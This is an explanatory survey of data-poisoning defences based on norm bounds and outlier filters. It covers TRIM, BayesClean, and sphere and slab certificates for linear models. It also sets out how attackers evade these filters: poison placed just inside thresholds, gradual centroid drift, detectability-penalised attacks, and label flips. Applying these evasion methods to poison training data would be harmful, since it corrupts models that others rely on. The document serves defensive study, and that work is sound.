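# Norm bounds and outlier detection as a general defence against data poisoning

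## What data poisoning is and why poisoned examples might stand out

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds examples to a machine-learning system's training data, or alters examples already in it, so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. The term also covers planting documents in a collection that a system searches before it answers. Attackers can often get access to the data easily. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that anyone who can open a user account can feed false data to a model trained on user data. For datasets gathered from the web, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains.

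Many defences rely on poisoned examples being unusual. If poisoned examples lie far enough from the clean ones, a defender can remove or shrink any example that is too large or too far out, without knowing which attack is under way. Whether they lie that far away depends a good deal on the attacker's goal.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, offered a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in 2006. The current version from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists three aims for poisoning. Indiscriminate attacks raise the overall error rate. In an early example from 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Targeted attacks change the output only on a few inputs chosen in advance. Backdoor attacks change the output whenever a trigger is present. In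 the first of these, BadNets (2017), researchers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them, and the trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had picked. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers to fool face recognition.

Attackers also differ in what they control. Some can only add examples, others can alter existing ones, and some choose the labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples carry labels that look correct to a person, usually because the attacker has changed a normal image very slightly. Han and colleagues report an earlier test in which 48 professional annotators inspected 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that altered the features and left the labels intact.

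A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and gray-box attackers fall in between. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Researchers usually assume a well-informed attacker, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. This can overstate what a real attacker knows. The 2012 paper *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumes the attacker has the exact training data, but says that this is generally unrealistic and that a real attacker could use a substitute sample from the same distribution.

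### Lengths, scores and thresholds

A model receives each example as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The Euclidean, or L2, norm of a vector is its length, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has norm 5. The centroid of a class is the mean of its examples. An outlier score measures how unusual an example is relative to the rest. The simplest is the distance from an example to the centroid of its class, ‖x − μ_y‖, where x is the example, y its label and μ_y the centroid for that label. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) gives the basic rule, which is to discard an example if this score exceeds a threshold τ. The points that pass this test make up the feasible set, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose poisoned examples from that set.

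A defender rarely knows the right distance threshold in advance and often chooses a share of the data to remove instead. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, give the example of discarding the most anomalous 5% of each class. In a class of 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, this rule removes about 50. If it catches all ten poisoned examples, it also removes 40 clean ones, so its false positive rate (the share of clean examples wrongly flagged) is 4%. If it catches none, the rate is 5%. A low false positive rate is therefore little evidence that the defence works. The clean examples it discards may also be the rare and informative ones.

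Instead of removing a vector that exceeds the threshold, a defender can clip it, shrinking it to the permitted length while keeping its direction. With a threshold of 1, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping spares legitimate outliers from deletion, but it leaves every poisoned item in the data with some of its influence. Li, Miller and colleagues (2022) make this criticism of clipping during training in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, noting that it reduces the effect of poisoned samples without eliminating them. Neither removal nor clipping affects poisoned items that an attacker has kept just inside the threshold.

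A defender can measure length in at least four places:

- the input itself, such as pixel values or word counts;
- the representation, meaning the vector of internal activations by which a neural network encodes an input;
- the gradient, meaning the direction and size of the change in the model's weights that would most quickly increase the error on one example (training steps the opposite way);
- the update that a participant sends in federated learning, where many clients train on their own data and a central server combines their changes to a shared model.

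An example can be ordinary in one of these places and extreme in another. A faint pattern added to a photograph barely changes the input, yet it may move the representation a long way.

### Why a few examples would have to pull hard

Poisoned examples might stand out because an attacker who controls a small share of the data needs each example to have a large effect. Koh and colleagues' intuition is that poisoned data resembling clean data will do little to change the learned model, so the attacker will want points that differ from the clean data.

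The simplest example is a mean. Take 1,000 clean values that average 0 and add 10 poisoned values, all equal to R. The new mean is 10R/1,010, or about 0.0099R. With R = 1,000, the mean moves to 9.9. If a filter removes all values beyond 3, the attacker's best choice is R = 3, which moves the mean by only about 0.03. Without a bound, a single poisoned value can move the mean by any amount. One value of 9,910, for example, moves it about as far as ten values of 1,000. Some learning algorithms have the same weakness, and Steinhardt and colleagues note that one poisoned point can in some cases change a model arbitrarily.

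The bound does not stop an attacker who has more examples. Shifting the mean by 0.1 takes 35 values if none can exceed 3, whereas 10 values of 10.1 would have been enough without the bound. Shifting it by 1 takes 500, and shifting it by 3 is impossible however many values the attacker adds. A norm bound therefore limits both how far each poisoned example can move the mean and how far any number of them can move it together.

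All of this supposes that the defender measures distance from a fixed point. Usually the defender has to estimate the centre from the same contaminated data. In the example with R = 1,000, the contaminated mean sits at 9.9, and if the clean values all lie between −3 and 3, a filter of radius 3 around that mean deletes every one of them. (It also deletes the poison, which is little comfort.)

An attacker can gradually shift a moving centre without ever exceeding the threshold. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that accepts a new point if it lies within radius r of the mean of earlier points, and then updates the mean. If n is the number of points in the average, including the new point x, the centre c becomes (1 − 1/n)c + x/n. Each accepted point therefore moves the centre by 1/n of its distance from the centre. The best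 point for the attacker lies on the boundary, in the direction of the malicious input they eventually want the detector to accept, and it moves the centre by r/n.

If the detector keeps every point, n grows and the steps shrink. With 1,000 points at the start, moving the centre three radii takes roughly 19,000 poisoned points, and the number grows exponentially with the distance, a result that Kloft and Laskov credit to Nelson and Joseph. If the detector drops old information as new points arrive, n stays fixed, the steps stay the same size, and about 3,000 points are enough. These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the traffic. Kloft and Laskov also showed that limiting the attacker's share of the traffic can put a strict upper bound on how far the attacker can move the centre. None of the poisoned points in this attack is an outlier when it arrives.

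The arithmetic of the mean carries over to simple classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and predicts one of two classes, +1 or −1, from the sign of the total. Write θ for the weights. Support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, train on the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y θᵀx)

The loss is zero when the model classifies the example correctly with a margin of at least 1. Below that margin, the gradient with respect to the weights is −yx. Since y is either +1 or −1, this vector is as long as x. A training step moves the weights in the direction yx, and doubling the length of the example doubles its contribution to the step.

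The finished model shows the same dependence. Koh and colleagues train with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², which discourages large weights. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero gives trained weights equal to 1/(λN) times the sum of yx over the examples that violate the margin, where N is the number of training examples. Examples exactly on the margin count in part. Ten poisoned examples among 1,010, none longer than r, can then contribute at most 0.0099r/λ directly to the weights, which is the same figure as for the mean, divided by λ. The poison can also affect the weights indirectly by changing which clean examples violate the margin.

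An example's length only limits its pull, though. A very long example on the correct side of the boundary has zero hinge loss and no pull. To do damage, an example's position has to conflict with its label. This fits how *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (Razmi and Xiong, 2021) describes strong attacks on classifiers, which usually start from real training examples, flip their labels, and then optimize the features.

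A bound on length also may not tightly limit movement in the direction that matters. Suppose clean examples have 10,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their norms cluster around 100, so any filter that keeps most clean data must permit lengths of about 100. An attacker can therefore set one feature to 100 and the rest to 0. Adding ten such examples to 1,000 clean ones shifts the mean of that feature by 0.99, about one standard deviation, and all ten pass the filter because their lengths are ordinary. The figure of 0.03 in the one-dimensional example was so small partly because a bound on length there directly limits the only feature.

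In neural networks, an input's norm is a poor guide to its influence on training, because many layers lie between the pixels and the gradient. But in one common setup, a developer keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only a new last layer. The gradient is then proportional to the representation, as Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) observe in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, so the representation has the same role as x in the hinge loss. This is a reason to measure norms inside the network or on the gradients themselves.

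### From rare traffic to distant points

The practice of cleaning training data before use goes back to computer security, where early methods made little use of distance. In 2008 Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues studied anomaly sensors in *Casting out Demons*. These programs learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic already contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat that attack as normal. Nobody can label millions of packets by hand, so the researchers looked for an automatic way to clean the data.

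Their method cuts a long stretch of traffic into short slices and trains a small "micro-model" on each. The main experiment split 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices, which gave 100 micro-models. Each micro-model then labels every packet in a further 100 hours of traffic as normal or abnormal. A packet's score is the share of micro-models that labelled it abnormal, optionally weighted by slice size. The method removes packets that score above a threshold V, and the final sensor is trained on the remaining packets.

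On real traffic from three hosts, a sensor named Anagram detected none of the attack packets before the cleaning and all of them after it. Its false positive rate on the busiest host rose only from 0.07% to 0.10%. On the same host, a second sensor, Payl, went from detecting none of the attack packets to detecting about 77% of them, but its false positive rate rose from 0.84% to 6.64%.

This sanitization method, the first for unlabelled data, assumes that a given attack is rare and short-lived. An attack that appears in a few slices corrupts only a few micro-models, and the others outvote them. Cretu and colleagues tested what happens when an attack is common by inserting one attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final sensor. Detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the host. They proposed that sites share their models of abnormal traffic, reasoning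 that an attacker would struggle to saturate every site at once.

Later researchers still gave each example a score and compared it with a threshold, but the score often measured distance from other data points instead of rarity over time. At first they noted that whether poisoned examples stood out depended on the attack. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) reports that the best-known attacks generate points far from genuine ones because those attacks include no mechanism to avoid detection, and it calls for future attacks to include one.

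Later papers tended to drop this condition. In 2021 Razmi and Xiong described outlier detectors as based on "the fact that poisoned data deviates from normal points". A year later Li and colleagues wrote that poisoned samples are generally atypical of the class whose label they carry. This is a somewhat different claim, since a handwritten 7 labelled as a 1 is atypical of the 1s but may have an ordinary norm. NIST's 2025 taxonomy refers to the "insight" that poisoned samples are typically different from regular ones. Yang and colleagues more carefully call the distance of poisons from clean data an assumption that such filters rely on, and say that stronger attacks easily break it.

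### Do deviate, must deviate

The claim that poisoned examples stand out can mean two things. The weaker version is that, in the attacks people have built and measured, the poison lies farther out than the clean data. The stronger version is that poison must lie outside the normal range to do serious harm. The weaker version is enough for a defender who faces only those attacks, but a general defence needs the stronger one, because an attacker who knows about the filter will look for harmful examples that pass it.

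The first claim can be measured, and it often holds for attacks designed without regard to detection. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, replicated one such attack and found that its poisoned point ended up on the edge of the permitted region, which the original attackers had drawn arbitrarily. The point's distance therefore partly reflects how the experimenters set up the problem.

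Some attacks produce poisoned examples that don't stand out, even though they weren't designed to evade a particular filter. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) examines an attack that forms its poisons by combining typical examples of a class. The poisons end up close to one another and to that class's mean, so a filter that measured distance from that mean would pass them. If they carry another class's label, their distance from that other class's mean may still reveal them. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a targeted clean-label attack on small photographs, includes a test of outlier filtering. Of every 500 images the filter removed, 248 on average were poisoned, compared with 200 if the images had been picked at random.

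The second claim is harder to settle because it concerns attacks that nobody has written yet. The worked example of the mean supports a conditional version: for a fixed number of poisoned examples and a fixed shift, some of the poison must lie at least a certain distance out. The damage a given shift does depends on the data. A small movement of the boundary between two classes may change many predictions if the classes overlap, but none if they are well separated. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated approximate upper bounds on the damage for particular datasets and filters. An indiscriminate attacker has to move the model far enough to spoil predictions in general, whereas a targeted attacker needs only one input to cross the boundary, and that input may already be close to it.

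Another premise is that poisoned examples are few. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, accept that attacks designed to use few points can need points that differ greatly from the clean ones. They argue that an attacker who avoids detection needs more points, because each has less effect, but can still reach the objective. Using more points can also be risky for the attacker, since NIST notes that sanitization against backdoors works better when the poison makes up a relatively large fraction of the data. Still, adding points may take very little effort. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the example of industrial sensors, which tend to come from a few suppliers and share the same vulnerabilities. An attacker who can compromise one can compromise many, and then has much less need for any single reading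 to look extreme.

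## Outlier filters against attacks on linear models, with and without a penalty for being detected

Whether poisoned examples stand out depends partly on whether the attack is penalised for conspicuous points. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), by Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, tested a filter for linear classifiers against an attack with no such penalty, and the filter worked well. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, a team that included two of the same researchers, later added a penalty in experiments mostly on linear regression, and several defences then did more harm than good.

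### An attacker with no reason to hide

Paudice and colleagues used what researchers call an optimal attack, which consists of two nested problems. The inner problem is the defender's ordinary training on the clean data T plus the poison P. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of P:

choose P to maximize L(V, w*), where w* minimizes L(T ∪ P, w)

Here L is the loss (the measure of error), w is the model's weights and V is a separate set of clean validation examples. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, so they can work out which model any given poison would produce.

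Strong attacks usually start from relabelled real examples, and this attacker picks those that the clean model gets most wrong under their new labels. Taking one example at a time, the attacker retrains the model, calculates which small change to the features would raise the validation loss fastest, and changes the example that way. The attacker repeats this until the loss stops rising. The only constraint on the poisoned examples is that each feature must stay within its valid range, so the attacker resets any feature that leaves its range to the nearest limit.

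Squared error makes distant points especially useful to an attacker. The classifier in these experiments minimizes (wᵀx + b − y)², where b is a constant and y is the label, +1 or −1. The gradient from one example is proportional to (wᵀx + b − y)x. Both factors usually grow with the length of x, so doubling the length of an already long example roughly quadruples its gradient. With the hinge loss, the gradient would only double.

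In a small demonstration, an attacker adds one point to a training set with two classes of 25 points each and two features that can range from −4 to 4. The validation loss keeps rising as the added point moves away from the real data, so the point ends up on the edge of the permitted square and noticeably shifts the decision boundary. Paudice and colleagues point out that without the square, the best position for the attack could be infinitely far away. This fits their explanation that the point lands far from the real data because the attack has no mechanism to avoid detection.

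Their filter works as follows:

1. The defender takes a set of examples that someone has checked and splits it by label.
2. For each label, the defender gives every checked example an outlier score. One version of the score is the Euclidean distance to the fifth-nearest checked example with the same label.
3. The defender sets the threshold for each label at a chosen percentile of these scores. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of clean examples should exceed it.
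4. When new, unchecked data arrive, the defender scores each example against the checked examples that share its label, and discards it if the score exceeds the threshold.

The researchers tried this on Spambase, a dataset of emails, and represented each email by 54 features recording whether particular words and characters appear. They also used the 1s and 7s from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 784 pixel values per image. They trained on 200 emails or 800 digits and averaged over ten random splits of the data. The poison share below is a fraction of the clean training data, so 20% means 40 poisoned emails added to 200 clean ones. The filter is the fifth-neighbour version at the 99th percentile.

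| Test error | 0% poison | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, no filter | 11.2% | 16.0% | 17.4% | 18.5% | 19.5% |
| Spambase, filter | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| MNIST, no filter | 3.7% | 8.7% | 21.0% | 29.6% | 39.1% |
| MNIST, filter | 3.9% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 7.0% |

On Spambase, the error with the filter did not change as the poison increased, which suggests that the filter caught essentially every poisoned email. On the digits, it prevented most of the damage at 20% poison but only about half at 5%. Of the scores tested, the one that compares the density of points around an example with the density around its neighbours did best on the emails and worst on the digits, where the error at 20% poison reached 15.5% with the threshold at the 90th percentile. The researchers attribute the poor result on the digits to the difficulty of estimating density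 with hundreds of features.

The checked set was as large as the training set (200 emails for Spambase and 800 images for the digits), so a defender could ignore the unchecked examples and train on the checked ones. The expected error would be about 11.2% on Spambase, slightly better than with the filter, and 3.7% on the digits, which is much better. The filter would be more useful when a small checked set is used to filter a far larger unchecked one, which is the use its designers describe. The experiment shows that this poison can be separated from clean data given a good reference set, but not how small that set can be.

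*Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) later tested the fifth-neighbour filter, with less encouraging results. The test used a newer version of the optimal attack, aimed at small neural networks, with 10% poison and seven datasets. The paper appears to report missed poison as a share of the whole dataset. The filter missed no poison on images of two kinds of clothing. On Spambase the missed poison came to 9.7% of the data, which would be nearly all the poison, and the average over the seven datasets was 3.6%, or more than a third of the poison. One possible reason for the reversal on Spambase is that Müller and colleagues used 57 features, whereas Paudice's team had dropped three and reduced the rest to present or absent. The attacker in the 2021 test also avoided extreme values, to make the poison at least somewhat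 hard to detect.

### Flipped labels

An attacker can also change labels and leave the features alone. Paudice and colleagues tested an attacker who flips labels at random and one who flips the labels that produce the largest error under a model trained on clean data.

On Spambase, random label flips at a 20% share raised the error to 18.0% without a filter, slightly less than the 19.5% from the optimal attack. With a filter, random flips did more damage than the optimal attack. When the filter used a score based on the nearest of 20 randomly chosen checked examples, the error was 14.9% under random flips and 11.6% under the optimal attack. An attacker who expected this filter would do better to flip labels at random, which takes no optimization and no knowledge of the model.

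The researchers attribute this to flipped examples lying closer, on average, to the genuine examples of the class whose label they carry. A flipped example is still real data, so its distance from its new class depends on how different the two classes are. The filter worked well against the second, more damaging kind of flip on the digits but had only a limited effect on Spambase, probably because the two digits look fairly distinct, whereas spam and legitimate mail share a lot of vocabulary.

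Some theoretical support for outlier filters assumes that this problem does not arise. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* gives a guarantee for a filter that keeps dense regions of the data and removes isolated points. The proof assumes that every poisoned point lies at least a minimum distance from the region the clean data come from. The researchers motivate this assumption by noting that, in a support vector machine, an example whose label has been flipped is separated from its new class by at least the width of the margin. But if the classes overlap, as they seem to on Spambase, there may be no such gap.

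### Trimming a regression

Regression models predict a number, called the response, such as a drug dose or a house price. An attacker can usually choose the response of a poisoned example as well as its features. Defenders therefore tend to look at the residual, the difference between an example's response and the model's prediction. A point can have a large residual even when its features and response are each ordinary, for instance a small house in a poor location with the price of a large one in a good location.

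The best-known defence of this kind is TRIM, which Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues designed for linear regression in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). If there are n clean points and p poisoned ones, and the defender knows p, TRIM starts by fitting a model to a random subset of n points. It then calculates the residual of every point in the full dataset, keeps the n with the smallest residuals, and refits the model. It repeats the selection and refitting until the loss stops changing. This must end, because each round before the last lowers the loss and there are only finitely many subsets of n points.

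There is also a guarantee, which is easy to derive for ordinary least squares. Let ε = p/n, and let E be the mean squared error of a model trained and measured on the clean data alone. Consider the choice of n points and model with the lowest total squared error. That total is at most nE, because one option is to keep exactly the clean points. At least n − p of the chosen points are clean, so the model's mean squared error on them is at most nE/(n − p), or E/(1 − ε). With 20 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, this limit is 1.25 times E, whatever the attacker does.

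The guarantee has two gaps. TRIM may stop at a subset that isn't the best one, and the bound doesn't cover the clean points that TRIM discards. The second gap widens quickly as the poison increases. If 45% of the whole dataset is poison, ε is about 0.82, so the bound is 5.5 times the clean error and covers only 18% of the clean points.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on models that predict warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with 4% to 20% of the training data poisoned. Their strongest attacks raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 155.7. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in every case.

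Jagielski's team also tested Huber regression, an older method from statistics. It squares small residuals, but beyond a set point the penalty grows only in proportion to the residual. This works like clipping, since a point with an enormous residual has no more influence on the fit than one just past the limit. On the house prices, Huber regression raised the error to 3.28 times that of the undefended model. The team explains that such methods are meant for noise and outliers, while their attack produced points distributed much like the training data.

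TRIM's good results depend on knowing p, which a real defender doesn't. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, put 4% poison into the same three datasets and ran TRIM with guesses of the poison rate from 0% to 10%. The error was lowest when the guess was right. Low guesses left poison in the data, and high guesses removed useful clean points.

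Their remedy, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses of the poisoned share and measures the error on the remaining points each time. On the warfarin data, that error fell by several orders of magnitude until the guess reached the true share, then barely changed. iTrim stops where the error levels off. On 26 datasets, it consistently beat TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%. On the warfarin data, 2% poison had raised the typical model's error by 29%, and iTrim brought it back to its level without poison.

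The kink exists because Müller and colleagues used an attack that moves responses from one end of the permitted range to the other, which gives the poisoned points very large residuals. If the poisoned residuals were about as large as the clean ones, we would have no reason to expect a kink.

### Making the attacker care about detection

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed an attack that produces such residuals. They kept the two nested problems but changed the attacker's goal to

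α × damage − (1 − α) × detectability

The damage is the model's mean squared error on clean validation data. The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much risk the attacker will accept. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, as in the older attacks, while at α = 0.1 the attacker cares mostly about avoiding detection. The researchers rescale the two terms so that neither overwhelms the other. Without rescaling, the poison in their demonstration jumped straight from obvious outliers to ordinary-looking points.

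The detectability term uses two copies of the regression line fitted to clean data, one shifted up by one residual standard deviation σ and the other shifted down by σ. It is the product of the poison's squared errors against these two lines. For a single point at distance r from the clean line, the term is proportional to (r² − σ²)². This expression is σ⁴ on the line, zero at one standard deviation, 9σ⁴ at two and 64σ⁴ at three. The attacker therefore has a strong reason to avoid placing points far from the line, but no reason to place them exactly on it, where they would do no damage.

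The attacker in this study knows the training data and the model but not the defence. This makes the results more worrying, since an attacker who tailored the poison to the defence could presumably do better.

The researchers poisoned from 0% to 45% of the training set in four datasets, which covered loan rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. They tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for unusual gradients. They measured each defence by its gain, the percentage by which it reduces the model's error compared with no defence. A negative gain means that the defence increased the error.

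Lowering α reduced the damage to the undefended model but also made the defences much less useful. At α = 0.1, the gain was negative for most of them. Huber regression performed poorly at every setting on all the datasets except appliances. Even at α = 1, where the attacker does not try to avoid detection, some defences helped only when the poison share was below about 15% and made matters worse above it. The attack harmed small neural networks more than linear regression, and the defences generally protected the networks less well.

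This may be partly because the researchers set the defences that need a rejection rate to discard 40% of the data, regardless of how much was poisoned. When only 5% is poisoned, most of the discarded data must be clean, and Müller's experiments with wrong guesses show that this does harm. A negative gain at low poison shares is therefore weak evidence against TRIM itself. But the setting can't explain everything, because in a separate demonstration Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, and it still began to miss some once the share passed about 24%.

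TRIM can fail even when given the right number of poisoned points, as this calculation shows. Suppose the clean responses are normally distributed around the true line with standard deviation σ. One attacker's poison makes up 3% of the whole dataset and lies 10σ above the line. Another's makes up 30% and lies 1σ above. If the poison has the same spread of features as the clean data, both attacks raise the fitted line by 0.3σ and increase the mean squared error on clean data by 9%.

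TRIM undoes the first attack immediately, because the poisoned points have by far the largest residuals. In the second attack, the poison lies 0.7σ from the fitted line, and half of the clean points lie farther away. When set to discard 30% of the data, TRIM discards only clean points. Of every 100 points in the dataset, it removes about 21 from below the line and 9 from above it, so the next fitted line is higher, at 0.56σ. Further rounds raise it to about 0.72σ. The error on clean data is then 52% above its original level, compared with 9% if the defender had not filtered the data.

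With enough poison, the fitted model moves so far towards the poisoned points that the clean points have larger errors, and a filter based on those errors removes the clean points instead. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that this happened in their own results.

### BayesClean

The same researchers proposed a replacement called BayesClean. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which estimates a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set. For each example, this gives a predicted response and a standard deviation that combines the noise in the data with the uncertainty about the weights. BayesClean accepts points close to the prediction, flags those somewhat farther out for inspection and rejects the rest. The defender doesn't need a trusted dataset or an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.

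The idea is that poison that doesn't fit the clean pattern makes the data look noisier. This raises the estimated standard deviation and widens the band of accepted points, so BayesClean is less likely to throw out clean data just because the model has shifted.

In the experiments, BayesClean's gain was steadier than that of TRIM and SEVER and sometimes increased with the amount of poison. BayesClean was competitive against small amounts of conspicuous poison, and it beat most of the other defences once the share of poison exceeded roughly 20% to 30%, including when the attacker was trying to avoid detection. DUTI also did well, except on the Boston house prices, but it relies on a small set of trusted examples. BayesClean was again competitive on neural networks, although Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that these remain harder to defend.

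BayesClean has limits of its own. The researchers rejected the flagged points too, which put the real cut-off at half a standard deviation. If clean responses are normally distributed around a correct prediction, a band that narrow contains only about 38% of them. (The formula in the paper compares the absolute value of the response with that of the prediction plus half a standard deviation. This isn't quite a band around the prediction, since with a prediction of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 it would accept a response of 0.)

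The premise that poison makes the data look noisier also fails if the poison is close enough to the line. In the calculation above, with 30% of the data placed 1σ above the line, the estimated noise variance falls to 0.91σ². The poison would have to lie more than about 1.2σ away to raise it. A filter that keeps only points within half a standard deviation of the fitted line would still reject all of the poison in this case. But because the poison has already moved that line, the filter would keep the wrong clean points, and a line fitted to them would be 0.28σ too high, hardly better than the 0.3σ before filtering.

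None of the attacks in this study used knowledge of how BayesClean works. The detectability term rewards poison points one standard deviation from the clean line, which is often outside BayesClean's cut-off. An attacker who knew the cut-off could move the points closer to the line and use more of them.

### How much deviation the damage requires

The claim that poisoned examples deviate held up well for the optimal attack in the 2018 experiment, but this reflected what that attacker was optimizing. The claim held up less well for flipped labels, and it stopped being a reliable basis for filtering once Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave the attacker a penalty for being detected.

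The claim that poison must deviate is partly true. In the regression example, a small share of poison can do severe damage only if its points are conspicuous. If poison makes up a share s of the whole dataset and all of it lies kσ above the line, it moves an undefended fit by skσ and multiplies the error on clean data by (1 + s²k²). To multiply the error by ten, an attacker with 20% of the data has to place the points 15σ above the line, where almost any filter would find them. An attacker who stays at 1σ can't raise the error by more than about 20%, even with 45% of the data.

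However, that limit applies to a model trained on all the data. With 30% poison at 1σ, the undefended line could move by only 0.3σ, but TRIM's removal of clean points increased the shift to 0.72σ. A defender who relies on the limit also has to make sure that the filter doesn't weaken it.

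## Sphere and slab filters: how much damage fits inside the bound

In the regression example, the possible damage depended on how far from the line the attacker could place the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to linear classifiers. Their method takes a clean dataset, a filter and a poison share ε, and computes an approximate upper limit on the error that any attack, known or not, could cause. The poison share is a fraction of the clean data, so 30% poison means 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

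They applied the method to two filters used together. As before, μ_y is the centroid of the class given by an example's label, and μ_−y is the centroid of the other class.

Sphere filter: keep (x, y) if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

Slab filter: keep (x, y) if |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The sphere filter is the basic distance rule described earlier, which measures distance across all directions together. The slab filter limits only the distance along the line that joins the two centroids. Its score is that distance multiplied by the gap between the centroids, so the threshold scales by the same factor. The defender might set r_y and s_y so that the filter removes 30% of the data.

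Each filter limits poisoned examples that the other would allow. As in the earlier example with 10,000 features, a sphere wide enough to keep most clean data lets a poisoned example sit many standard deviations from the centre in a single direction. If that direction points straight towards the other class, a slab that keeps 70% of the clean data limits the distance to about one standard deviation. But the slab alone would allow any distance perpendicular to that line.

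### Deriving the limit

Let D_c be the n clean training examples, D_p the poison and F the feasible set. L(θ; S) is the total loss of a model with weights θ on a set S, and ℓ(θ; x, y) is its loss on one example. The defender filters the data, trains a model and wants an upper bound on its loss on new data. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Replace the loss on new data with the average loss on the clean training data. This is an approximation.
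2. Add the loss on whatever poison passes the filter. Losses are never negative, so the total can only go up.
3. Assume that the defender trains on all the clean data plus the surviving poison, although the filter really removes some clean examples too. This is the other approximation. The model now minimizes exactly the quantity we are measuring, and the worst case is

   M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

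4. Swap the maximum and the minimum. The attacker now chooses the poison after seeing the model, which can only help the attacker. Against a fixed model, the best choice is to put all the poison at the single permitted point with the highest loss. So M is at most the minimum over θ of

   U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε × max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

Any model gives a valid limit. A model with all-zero weights has a hinge loss of 1 on every example, so U is 1 + ε, which is valid but useless. To get a useful limit, we need a model that does well on the clean data and has no large loss anywhere in the feasible set. Since the hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, a limit of 0.07 on the average loss is also a limit of 7% on the error rate.

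A small example shows how the filter's radius affects the possible damage. Suppose the data has one feature, with all clean examples of class +1 at 2 and all those of class −1 at −2. If the radius is 1, a model with weight θ = 1 has zero loss on the clean data and on every example the filter permits, so U is zero and no amount of poison does harm. If the radius is 3, the attacker can put an example labelled +1 at −1, where its loss is 1 + θ. With 30% poison, the lowest value of U is then 0.45, at θ = 0.5.

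In this second case, though, a model trained on the poisoned data also ends up at θ = 0.5 and still classifies every clean example correctly. The 0.45 is entirely loss on the poison, which entered at step 2. The limit is close to the real damage only when the trained model fits the poison well.

The limit, which Steinhardt and colleagues call a certificate, assumes that both approximations hold. Step 1 fails if the model overfits, but limiting the size of the weights controls this, and the possible discrepancy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Step 3 fails if the filter removes clean examples that matter. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that this effect should be small as long as the filter isn't too aggressive, but the argument is somewhat weaker for a filter that discards 30% of the data.

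The calculation needs the clean data, so it can test a filter before deployment but can't guarantee the performance of a system already running on suspect data. It also needs a convex loss, which has no poor local minima where training could get stuck. That rules out neural networks trained end to end, because an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum.

### An attack to match the certificate

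To find a low value of U, Steinhardt and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with a blank model and repeats three steps:

1. Find the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model, and record U.
2. Add that example to a growing attack set.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the clean data plus ε times its loss on that example.

For the hinge loss, the search in the first step minimizes yθᵀx inside the sphere and the slab, which standard software can do quickly. The algorithm runs for εn rounds, one for each example the attacker may add. The lowest recorded U is the certificate, and the collected examples are an attack that someone could carry out.

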